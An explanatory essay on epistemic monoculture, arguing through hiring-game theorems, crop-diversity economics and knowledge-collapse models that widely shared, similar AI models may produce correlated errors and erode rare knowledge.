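# Epistemic monoculture: similar AI models, shared error and the lessons of crop diversity

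## What epistemic monoculture means and why shared error matters

Epistemic monoculture is a state in which many people form their beliefs with the help of the same AI model, or of models so alike that they make the same errors. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and "monoculture" is a farming term for growing one crop, often a single variety, across a wide area. As Spiro (2026) points out in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of forecasts by AI models, a single variety gives the highest yield in normal conditions, but one disease can ruin the whole crop.

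Suppose a million people want the answer to the same yes-or-no question, such as whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Each asks a different adviser, and each adviser is right nine times in ten. If the advisers err independently, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer, and the other 900,000 can contradict them. If they all instead ask one AI model that is also right nine times in ten, everyone gets the wrong answer to about one question in ten, and nobody in the group has a different answer that might raise a doubt. Over many questions, an average of 100,000 people per question are misled either way, but with one model the mistakes affect everyone at once and are harder to notice. Asking three models instead of one helps only to the extent that they err on different questions.

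### Models and crops

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. During training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of text well, much of it from the public internet. Wording, examples and opinions that occur often in this training data therefore tend to occur often in the answers. The company then tunes the model on human preferences by having people compare alternative answers to the same request and training the model further toward the kind they favour. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all use models of this type. Spiro suggests that such models may resemble one another because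 their makers draw on the same public internet, tune toward similar notions of a helpful answer and build on the same basic design.

In farming, a cultivar is a variety that breeders have developed and named. Plants of one cultivar are usually near-copies of each other, so they ripen together, and a disease that can infect one can infect them all. A landrace is a population of plants that farmers in one place have sown, harvested and resown for generations. It suits local conditions and is genetically mixed, so neighbouring plants differ. Genetic erosion is the loss over time of varieties, or of genetic variants within a crop. Growers can restore diversity with variety mixtures and refuges. A variety mixture is two or more cultivars of one crop growing together in a field. A refuge is an area that a farmer plants without a protective trait, such as a built-in insecticide, so that pests resistant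 to the trait do not take over.

The blight that struck maize in the United States in 1970 attacked many hybrids with different names but the same inherited weakness. The worry is that AI models from different companies could also share a weakness.

### Three kinds of sameness

Homogenization is the process by which outputs, decisions or beliefs become more alike. In discussions of AI, the word covers three situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

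When many people use the same model, they get similar answers because the answers come from one source. The wording still varies, since the software usually picks tokens partly at random and users phrase their questions differently.

Different models may give similar answers, in which case switching from one company's assistant to another's changes little. Agreement alone is weak evidence that models have something in common, because sources that are usually right will usually agree. Two independent advisers who each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. That 82% is the baseline for independent sources. Only agreement above it points to something shared, and even then the sources may just find the same questions hard.

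People's own essays, business plans, diagnoses and political opinions may also become more alike. Most of the harm that people fear would come from this, but it does not follow automatically from using similar tools, since a million people could consult one model and then ignore it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists separate bodies of research on models, on their users and on society, and criticizes the research on models for often failing to identify the topics or perspectives on which models converge. That gap matters because some convergence is harmless, such as agreement on the boiling point of water.

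### How many people use how few models

The first kind of sameness, many people using one model, is the easiest to measure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that this was a monthly count, up 350 million in a year. Many people presumably use both, so adding the totals would count them twice.

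Estimates of each company's share of use vary widely because analysts count different things. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counts users, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's shares for the end of May. The marketing firm Momentic counts website visits in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Graphite counts sessions on websites and apps together, so one heavy user counts as much as many light ones, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

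| What the analysts count | Period in 2026 | ChatGPT | Rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | End of May | 46.4% | Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Web visits, seven assistants | October | 56.6% | Gemini 24.7% | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions, six assistants | September | over 81% | None reaches 10% | EconoTimes |

On the May figures, two users picked at random have a roughly 30% chance of using the same company's assistant. For two sessions picked at random from Graphite's count, the chance is about two in three. Use is concentrated by either measure, and worldwide shares can understate uniformity within a country. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek, for example, receives 73.2% of visits in China to the seven assistants Momentic tracks. Among phone apps, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistants in early 2026 (Sensor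 Tower, 2026).

These counts probably understate how many people depend on the leading models. Graphite's estimate uses data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, and TNW's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* points out that Similarweb's figures leave out AI inside other apps and direct calls to a model from other companies' software. A customer-service chatbot or a homework app may well run one of the same few models under another name.

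ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026. That made the world's sources of advice more diverse only if Gemini and Claude make different mistakes from ChatGPT.

### What correlation does to a crowd

Correlated error is the tendency of two sources to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way. Its harm is easiest to see in systems that combine many opinions into one, such as votes, markets and panels of doctors.

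Let N sources each estimate the same quantity, say the size of next year's wheat harvest. Each source is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many questions, and each has error variance v, the average of its squared errors. The errors of any two sources have correlation r. At r = 0, knowing one source's error is no help in guessing the other's. At r = 1, the errors rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the N errors added together is Nv for the sources taken singly plus N(N − 1)rv for the links between them. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the average:

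v(r + (1 − r)/N)

The average of independent sources would have an error variance of v divided by their number. So N correlated sources are worth only this many independent ones:

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is 0.2, 100 sources are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and when r is 0.8, to about 1.25. Adding more sources barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 when r is 0.2.

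The million independent advisers in the opening example were therefore an idealization, since real people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which makes a crowd of any size worth at most three to ten independent forecasters. The three models in Spiro's own test, all of the GPT-4o generation, had an average correlation of 0.77, which made them worth about 1.2. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, whether or not they think alike. Still, it suggests that a population that moves from people to models stands to lose a handful of independent opinions, far fewer than a million but possibly most of those it had.

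A shared model can make up for correlated errors if it is accurate enough. At r = 0.2, the average of a very large crowd has an error variance of 0.2v, so a shared model beats that average only if its variance is below a fifth of a single person's. Each individual, however, gains as soon as the model is more accurate than the adviser it replaces. Between those two thresholds, everyone has a good reason to switch, but the group's pooled judgment gets worse when they all do. Economists study a version of this problem called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized it in 2021 for decision-makers who score candidates, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

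Averaging does not reduce a bias that every source shares. If each source has the same bias b, the expected squared error of the average is b² + v(r + (1 − r)/N), and increasing N does not shrink b². If a million forecasters all put the harvest 10% too high, their average is also 10% too high. The error correlation r does not reveal this bias, because it measures how errors vary around their means, not the means themselves. Two models could have a low error correlation and still err in the same direction on every question. The errors of Spiro's three models were correlated, and all three models also overestimated, on average, the chance that an event would happen.

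### Knowledge that few people hold

Correlated error harms many people at once. A second, slower harm is the neglect of minority knowledge, which can happen even when nobody receives a false answer. Minority knowledge is true or useful knowledge that few people hold or few texts record, such as a local way of storing grain or a research finding published only in a small language. A model that favours what is common in its training data will tend to leave it out. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that even correct answers can narrow a user's access to knowledge if the model keeps offering one explanation or line of reasoning where several are valid. In its tests, leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. This does almost no harm to one user in one afternoon, but the concern is what happens when most people get most of their explanations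 this way for twenty years.

The feared outcome is knowledge collapse, a lasting narrowing of the knowledge that people encounter and use, even if the rest survives somewhere. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) rightly separates it from the homogenization of models' output, which leads to collapse only if people come to rely on that output and stop looking elsewhere. The process may then reinforce itself. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a cycle in which people absorb the models' tendency toward the typical into their own language and reasoning. Some of what they then write will become training data. Model collapse is a narrower, technical problem, the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. It can contribute to knowledge collapse, but even if a library kept every rare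 text safe and every model trained on them, people might still never come across what the texts contain.

Shared error is easier to repair than lost knowledge. People tend to notice a shared error once someone acts on it and the result is bad, and the company can then correct the model for all its users at once. Knowledge that drops out of use produces no such failure to investigate, and if the last people who understood it die without writing it down, nobody can restore it. Losing knowledge also makes shared errors harder to catch, because when a widely shared answer is wrong, the person who can say so is often someone with an unusual source, such as a farmer whose grandmother remembered the last time the valley flooded.

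People disagree about how much this will matter in practice, and there are three broad views. Some think shared models will make everyone err together, so that mistakes that used to cancel out hit hospitals, markets and voters at the same time. Others think people recover from sudden failures, and that the more serious loss is rare knowledge, which gradually falls out of use and may be gone for good. A third group thinks convergence is mostly harmless or even useful, because people often come to agree when they stop making avoidable mistakes, and a fault in a shared tool needs fixing only once.

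## The view that shared models make everyone err together

People who hold this view worry that switching to a shared AI model can help each user and still hurt the group. They can believe this without thinking that AI models give bad advice. The clearest proof concerns hiring.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can see. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a ranking from an algorithm also available to its rival. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either staff, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked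 candidate still available on its list, and candidates accept any offer.

A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. There are three candidates, A, B and C, in order of true merit. Hiring A is worth 1 to a firm. B is very slightly better than C, but both are worth so little that we can count them as 0, so all that matters is whether somebody hires A. The rankings come from the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which the probability of a ranking is divided by a constant, φ, for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. A higher φ makes an accurate ranking more likely. In this example, φ is 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm.

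| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, staff | Probability, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The algorithm ranks A first 60.2% of the time, while the staff do so only 57.1% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, so they miss A only when that list ranks A last. One of them therefore hires A 87.6% of the time.

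If both firms rely on their staff, the first firm hires A 57.1% of the time. It hires B 28.6% of the time, and the other firm's list then ranks A above C with probability 76.2%. It hires C 14.3% of the time, and the other firm's list then ranks A above B with probability 66.7%. The chance that one of the two firms hires A is therefore 0.571 + 0.286 × 0.762 + 0.143 × 0.667 = 0.884, which is slightly higher than when both use the algorithm, even though the staff are less accurate.

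Neither firm has a reason to use them, though. Each firm's own chance of hiring A looks like this:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| Firm uses its staff | 43.1% | 44.2% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 43.8% when it could have had 44.2%. The firms would find A most often, 89.4% of the time, if one used the algorithm and the other relied on its staff.

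The loss arises because a firm that hires second from a shared list is still affected by the mistake that put the wrong person on top, whereas an independent list gives the candidate who should have been first another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. Under their assumptions, the committee does better to hire its first choice and rank the remaining candidates from scratch the next day than to take its second choice from the original list.

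Their theorem generalizes the example. For any level of staff accuracy, there is some higher level of algorithm accuracy at which both firms will choose the algorithm and the total value of the people they hire will fall. This holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the next one on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left. The loss occurs under ordinary conditions, whereas the usual worry about monoculture is that it works well until something unexpected happens.

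### When the hiring effect vanishes

The two conditions hold for some kinds of ranking error but not others. They always hold in the Mallows model, but that model doesn't account for how far apart the candidates are, so it is as likely to swap two neighboring candidates who differ greatly as two who are nearly equal. A more realistic approach adds random noise to each candidate's true value and ranks the results. If the noise follows a bell curve, or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, the conditions hold for any three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the first condition fails, and a firm hiring second does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

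The effect disappears in the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top down by drawing from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Earlier draws affect later ones only by removing people from the pool, so the second name on a shared list is as good, on average, as the top remaining name on a fresh list. Firms therefore lose nothing by sharing a ranking and do best with the most accurate one they can get.

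Even where the effect exists, it tends to be small. The loss in the example is about 1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts A first between roughly 59% and 62% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own staff, and if it is more accurate, it is good enough that sharing it is better for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with bell-curve noise, and in a case with three firms and four candidates the value per firm drops only from 0.552 to 0.551.

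They left open how bad the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that when firms choose their rankings selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, provided that no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Losing up to half of the achievable value would still be serious, but the result rules out the collapse that talk of monoculture tends to suggest.

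The theorem also does not apply directly to people asking chatbots questions, because any number of people can hold the same true belief, whereas two firms cannot hire the same person. But in both cases, what is good for each user can differ from what is good for all of them, a problem farmers have faced for much longer.

### Two farms and one variety

Heal, Walker and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic Diversity and Interdependent Crop Choices in Agriculture*, describe two neighbouring farms that can each plant one of two varieties. Suppose that a severe infestation starts on a given farm with probability 10% if it grows variety 1 and 16% if it grows variety 2, and that it costs the farmer 100. If both farms grow the same variety, an infestation on one spreads to the other half the time. If they grow different varieties, it never spreads. (The set-up is theirs, the numbers are invented.)

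If both farmers plant variety 1, each expects to lose 14.5, with 10 from infestations that start on their own farm and 4.5 from those that spread from next door (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100). A farmer who switched to variety 2 would expect to lose 16, so neither switches, and their expected losses total 29. If one of them did switch, the total would fall to 26, because that farmer would lose 1.5 more and the neighbour 4.5 less. But the farmer deciding whether to switch doesn't take the neighbour's losses into account.

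Farmers sometimes diversify without encouragement. If the risk for variety 2 were below 14.5%, one of the two would plant it out of self-interest. If it were above 19%, planting variety 1 on both farms would be best for the pair. Between those figures, the pair would do better if one farmer planted variety 2, but neither would choose to, because whoever did would be slightly worse off. Heal and colleagues suggest a "homogeneity tax" on the seed of popular varieties, which would make farmers pay for the risk they add.

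Weitzman (2000), in *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy*, adds that the risk may take years to show. Let a crop cover B plots, let S kinds of pathogen be able to attack it, and let each kind destroy any given plot with a tiny probability ε. If the plots fail independently, the chance of losing the whole crop is

[1 − (1 − ε)^S]^B

If S were fixed, planting more plots would make total loss less likely. But Weitzman treats a crop as an island for its parasites, and ecologists have found that larger islands support more species, so he assumes that S grows as kB^z, where k and z are positive constants. The chance of total loss then eventually rises toward 1 as the crop expands. Because new pathogens take time to evolve, farmers can keep expanding for years before they notice anything wrong. Weitzman admits that applying the island rule on this scale is a "leap of faith", and he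 expects the damage to appear as steadily rising spending on crop protection rather than a sudden loss of food.

Weitzman compares farmers to fishermen who share a fishing ground. Each farmer takes some risks into account, such as the chance that the failure of one crop will raise the price of others. But a single farmer bears almost none of the extra disease that one more field of a popular crop causes worldwide. In Weitzman's model, the best share of land for a crop is proportional to e^(τ/λ), where τ is its profitability and λ is the weight that society gives to security. If one of two crops is more profitable by λ, it should get about 73% of the land, and if it is more profitable by 3λ, about 95%. The other crop's share never falls to zero, because even a small planting adds security while giving up little profit.

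Some evidence from real fields suggests that neighbours' choices matter. Antoine, Bourgeon and de Sousa (2025), in *Agricultural Productivity and Biodiversity Effects*, studied 40 crops in 41,820 counties, using soil and climate to separate the effect of diversity on yields from the effect of yields on what farmers plant. They estimate that a 1% increase in a county's crop diversity raises maize yields by 6% and wheat yields by 1.7%. The maize figure is hard to believe, because a review they cite, covering 52 studies, found an average economic gain of 0.75%. They also measure diversity between crops, not between varieties of one crop. Still, the effect is in the direction Heal and Weitzman would predict.

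A farmer who plants the common variety puts the neighbours' fields at greater risk. Someone who switches to a popular AI model harms others differently, because other people lose someone who might have told them that their answers were wrong, although the switch doesn't make those answers any worse. Like the farmer, the person switching does not take the harm to others into account.

The incentive to switch may be stronger with chatbots than with hiring algorithms, because chatbots save so much work. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) models a person who compares methods by their expected benefit minus the effort they take. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, working it out alone takes effort equivalent to 3, and asking the model takes none. That person will ask the model even if it seems 25 percentage points less likely to be right, since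 the expected loss of 2.5 is smaller than the effort saved. People in Ghafouri's model may therefore adopt a shared tool just because it is easier, whereas in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model the tool has to be more accurate before everyone adopts it.

### Inquiry that stops too early

Shared models may also influence which questions people investigate. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this argument about science in *Nature* in 2024. They warned of a "monoculture of knowing", in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools and neglect the rest, and of a "monoculture of knowers", in which AI that seems objective crowds out people with different standpoints. Scientists might then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test.

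The philosopher Kevin Zollman had already found, in computer simulations, that sharing evidence can make a community settle too early. His simulated scientists chose between two methods, learning from their own results and those of the colleagues they were linked to. Communities in which everyone saw all the results agreed faster than communities with fewer links, but they settled on the worse method more often.

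A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an old treatment is known to cure half of all patients. A new one cures 60%, but nobody knows that yet. Fifteen doctors try the new treatment on one patient each and will give it up if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 21% chance that bad luck will make them all give up the better treatment. If they instead form three groups of five that keep separate records, each group has a 32% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 3%. At least one group nearly always continues and can later show the others what it found. However, at least one group will probably give up, and its patients will get the worse treatment in the meantime.

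Keeping separate records helps only when there is little early evidence and the options are similarly effective. If the new treatment cured 90% of patients, doctors who pooled their records would wrongly reject it only about once in 30,000 trials, and separate records would be pointless.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) ran a similar test in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. In their simulations, 1,000 people chose one after another between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. The more the people were divided into groups with separate records, the more often society as a whole gathered enough evidence to identify the better option. This result carries extra weight because Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, and he and Hedden now think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. They reject most of the objections they examine but call this one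 "perhaps the most compelling".

A widely used AI model could serve as the pooled record. If everyone who asks it about a treatment gets the answer that it looks unpromising, few people will try the treatment, and little new evidence about it will reach the next model's training data.

Shared models might also narrow how people reason. In the 2026 version of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues compare AI with schools, books and search engines. Those also spread standard ways of thinking, but people had to learn a method and adapt it to what they already knew, whereas a chatbot can give them the finished reasoning. Sourati and colleagues are particularly concerned about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before answering and favours explicit,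 linear arguments. They worry that people who rely on it will make less use of intuitive or abstract reasoning, which is harder to write down but sometimes solves the problem.

They also concede that too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. Their point about reasoning is a plausible conjecture. It would matter a great deal if true, because two people who start from the same facts can catch each other's mistakes if they reason differently, but will tend to make the same mistakes if they reason in the same way.

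### Why choosing the best sources is not enough

Some people who hold this view think that consulting only the most reliable sources would make shared error worse, because a source that is less reliable overall can be better at exposing mistakes.

If an adviser gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a second adviser who is just as accurate but shares four of the five errors will expose only one of them. An independent adviser who is right only 80% of the time will, on average, contradict four of the five errors but also 19 of the 95 correct answers, so somebody has to look into 23 disagreements to find four errors. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm an error does, but a person who keeps only the two 95% advisers doesn't have the option.

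Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, depends on disagreement among its users. It selects notes found helpful by users who usually disagree with each other. If most users took their opinions from the same assistant, their agreement would be poor evidence that a note was right, and fewer of them would think of writing one.

Testing each source separately does not reveal the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives the example of a small group of qualified applicants who are missing by chance from the data that several firms use to train their models. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^n. If the group is one person in a thousand and the sample is a thousand people, that probability is 37%. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group and still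 have very high overall accuracy. If three firms had each collected their own sample, the chance that all three missed the group would be 5%.

### What has to be true for the view to hold

All of these arguments assume that the models people use make the same mistakes. Spiro found a high error correlation among three models, which fits that assumption, but three models from one generation are limited evidence. It also matters what a shared model replaces. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A single shared estimate, no more accurate than each firm's own, did worse than separate estimates, but a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. A language model trains on the writing of millions of people, so it could resemble that average more than one person's opinion, and the view holds only if a model discards more independent judgment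 than it combines.

The view also depends on people acting on what the models tell them, mostly without checking. Hiring software can produce shared errors without persuading anyone, because it decides which applications a person sees. Bommasani (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure of human consideration. A chatbot can produce shared errors only if people believe it. Ghafouri's model explains why they might do so even when they have doubts, but the model is theoretical and does not measure how people actually behave.

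The last condition is that nothing else catches the errors. In a competitive market, rivals often have a reason to catch them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if every firm overlooks the same good candidates, a firm that finds another way to spot them can hire them easily. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) likewise shows that firms do much better when they take into account that their rivals see the same recommendations than when they simply follow the recommendations. Nobody earns a similar reward for noticing that a million people have the same wrong idea about a medicine or a historical event, unless the mistake does visible damage. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that even in hiring, small losses can go unnoticed for a long time because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

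## The view that rare knowledge will be lost for good

People who hold this view worry less about AI's errors than about the knowledge people will stop looking for, some of which may be impossible to recover.

### Cheap answers from the middle

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates 25 people deciding how to learn about the world. A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, a person can take a random sample from the whole curve, take a sample from an AI system with less effort, or do neither. Sampling the whole curve might mean spending a week in an archive, while using the AI might mean reading a chatbot's two-paragraph summary. The AI's samples all come from the middle of the curve. In the main version of the model, they stay within 0.75 standard deviations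 of the average, which excludes over 40% of the curve.

Public belief is a second curve, which the simulation fits to the 100 most recent samples of both kinds. People earn more the closer their sample brings this curve to the true one. That should protect rare knowledge, since a sample from the tails becomes more valuable as fewer people look there. But people don't know a sample's value in advance, so they estimate it from what each kind earned in recent rounds, and they revise their estimates gradually. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over, assumes that the public curve covers everything there is to know, and searches only within that range.

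Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations the gap is 0.09 if AI costs as much as the full search, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is half the price. By Peterson's calculation, the 20% discount leaves public belief 2.3 times as far from the truth. (He puts the figure for half price at 3.2 times, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.)

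The result depends heavily on how much of the curve the AI's samples cover. The effect is minimal if they reach two standard deviations from the average, which leaves out only about 5% of the curve. The result also depends on how quickly people learn, because those who soon notice that rare knowledge has become valuable go back to seeking it out.

The loss becomes a collapse because each new generation is assumed to start from what the previous one kept. Without that assumption, the public would lose part of the tails and the damage would stop there. Suppose everyone used only the AI and the true curve were a standard bell curve. Cutting it at 0.75 standard deviations would reduce its spread to 42% of the original. A second generation that did the same to what it inherited would be left with 17%, and a third with 7%. Peterson suggests that the same thing could happen quickly, without new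 human generations, if people read AI summaries of AI-written articles that draw on AI-edited encyclopedia pages.

*Narrowing the Horizon* notes that chatbots are becoming easier to reach than alternatives such as libraries. They also often save far more than half the effort, so in this respect they fit the model. But their limits are less rigid than the model's fixed cut-off. When Peterson asked several chatbots for philosophers' views on well-being, requests that named a region produced a much more varied list than general ones. This helps only users who think to ask, such as those who already suspect that Islamic philosophers have something to offer.

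### Good advice and less learning

In Peterson's model, knowledge shrinks because the AI's answers are narrow. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that knowledge could also shrink if AI gave every user accurate advice tailored to their situation.

They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a fault gets working software and may also post an explanation on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The programmer benefits from the software, while the explanation mostly benefits strangers. If an AI system supplies the fix, nobody writes the explanation.

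General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so each generation has to renew it. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the current state of the world, and let e be the effort each person puts into learning. The next generation's stock is

1/(s + 1/(X + ke))

where s is how fast the world changes and k is how much a unit of effort adds to the shared stock. If X is 1 and s is 0.1, effort has to add about 0.11 per generation just to keep the stock level. If everyone stops learning, the stock falls to 0.91 after one generation and to half after ten.

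People put effort into learning according to how much it benefits them. Better AI advice lowers that benefit, because it already covers much of what they would have found out about their own case. A smaller stock of general knowledge lowers it further, because knowledge of the case is then harder to use. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces the stock but doesn't eliminate it. If it is above 4, the stock shrinks to nothing once it is below a critical level. Better AI raises that level, and when the AI is accurate enough, the stock shrinks to nothing however large it was at the start.

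An elasticity of 4 is high. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 41%, whereas studies of individual workers usually find that hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. People may give up looking things up much more readily than paid work, but nobody knows the elasticity for it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the model for depending on this unmeasured quantity and for assuming that AI cannot create general knowledge. AI already does so in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI add some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, although better personal advice still lowers it.

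In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability. The same objection applies to Peterson's simulation, in which newcomers never meet anyone who remembers a wider range.

The knowledge at risk here is the common stock, not minority knowledge, but the model does imply that small communities are more fragile. When more people pool what they learn, AI can become more accurate before the stock collapses, so a trade with a few hundred practitioners would be in danger well before medicine or programming. In the model, better sharing of knowledge always helps, whereas better AI advice helps only up to a point. For the case in which effort is very elastic, Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider withholding AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently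 limiting how accurate the advice can be. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions.

### Hearing one's own opinion back

Alternatives can also disappear because people mistake a model's repetition of their own beliefs for independent confirmation. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn from people, people adopt some of the models' claims, and later models learn from those people. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs has become dominant and lasting and the alternatives have faded or vanished.

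In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but unbiased, so a person who relied on them alone would eventually get the right answer. People also tell the AI their current estimates. The AI combines them and reports the result, and people treat the report as independent evidence, even though it contains what they themselves told it. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

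n × a × b

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echoes fade and the group finds the truth. With weights of 0.2, the product is 4, so old evidence quadruples in weight on every trip and outweighs new measurements. People then grow ever more certain of whatever the first few rounds suggested. Whenever the product is above 1, the probability that they settle on the true value is zero.

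The group may still end up close to the truth. In this example the early measurements of 100 people all count, so the group would be stuck with an error roughly a tenth the size of one person's typical error. Lock-in does more damage if the early evidence was biased, or if the truth later changes and people are too certain to notice. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so lock-in among a billion users is less certain than the formula suggests.

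*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model and finds that when an AI system updates too quickly on what people believe, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of circumstances. In this model, people also learn less well about at least one thing when a single global system replaces specialized local ones.

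People can break such loops by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. Easy copying alone left the population no better off, a result called Rogers' paradox, but the paradox disappeared when people whose copied solution had failed could then learn for themselves. This works only if people can tell that the solution failed and can still learn without the AI.

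### Looking for lock-in

To see how the loop might work with opinions, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. They started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. The same model simulated an expert who read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions. On every topic, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme.

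However, one model played every part, and no new evidence arrived from outside. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six other language models to imitate 391 British participants who had read comments from the same forum. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues warn that simulations with many rounds may drift from realistic behaviour. The participants often kept their initial opinion, so real users might converge much more slowly than simulated ones, or not at all.

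The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. If models were feeding people's opinions back to them, diversity should start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

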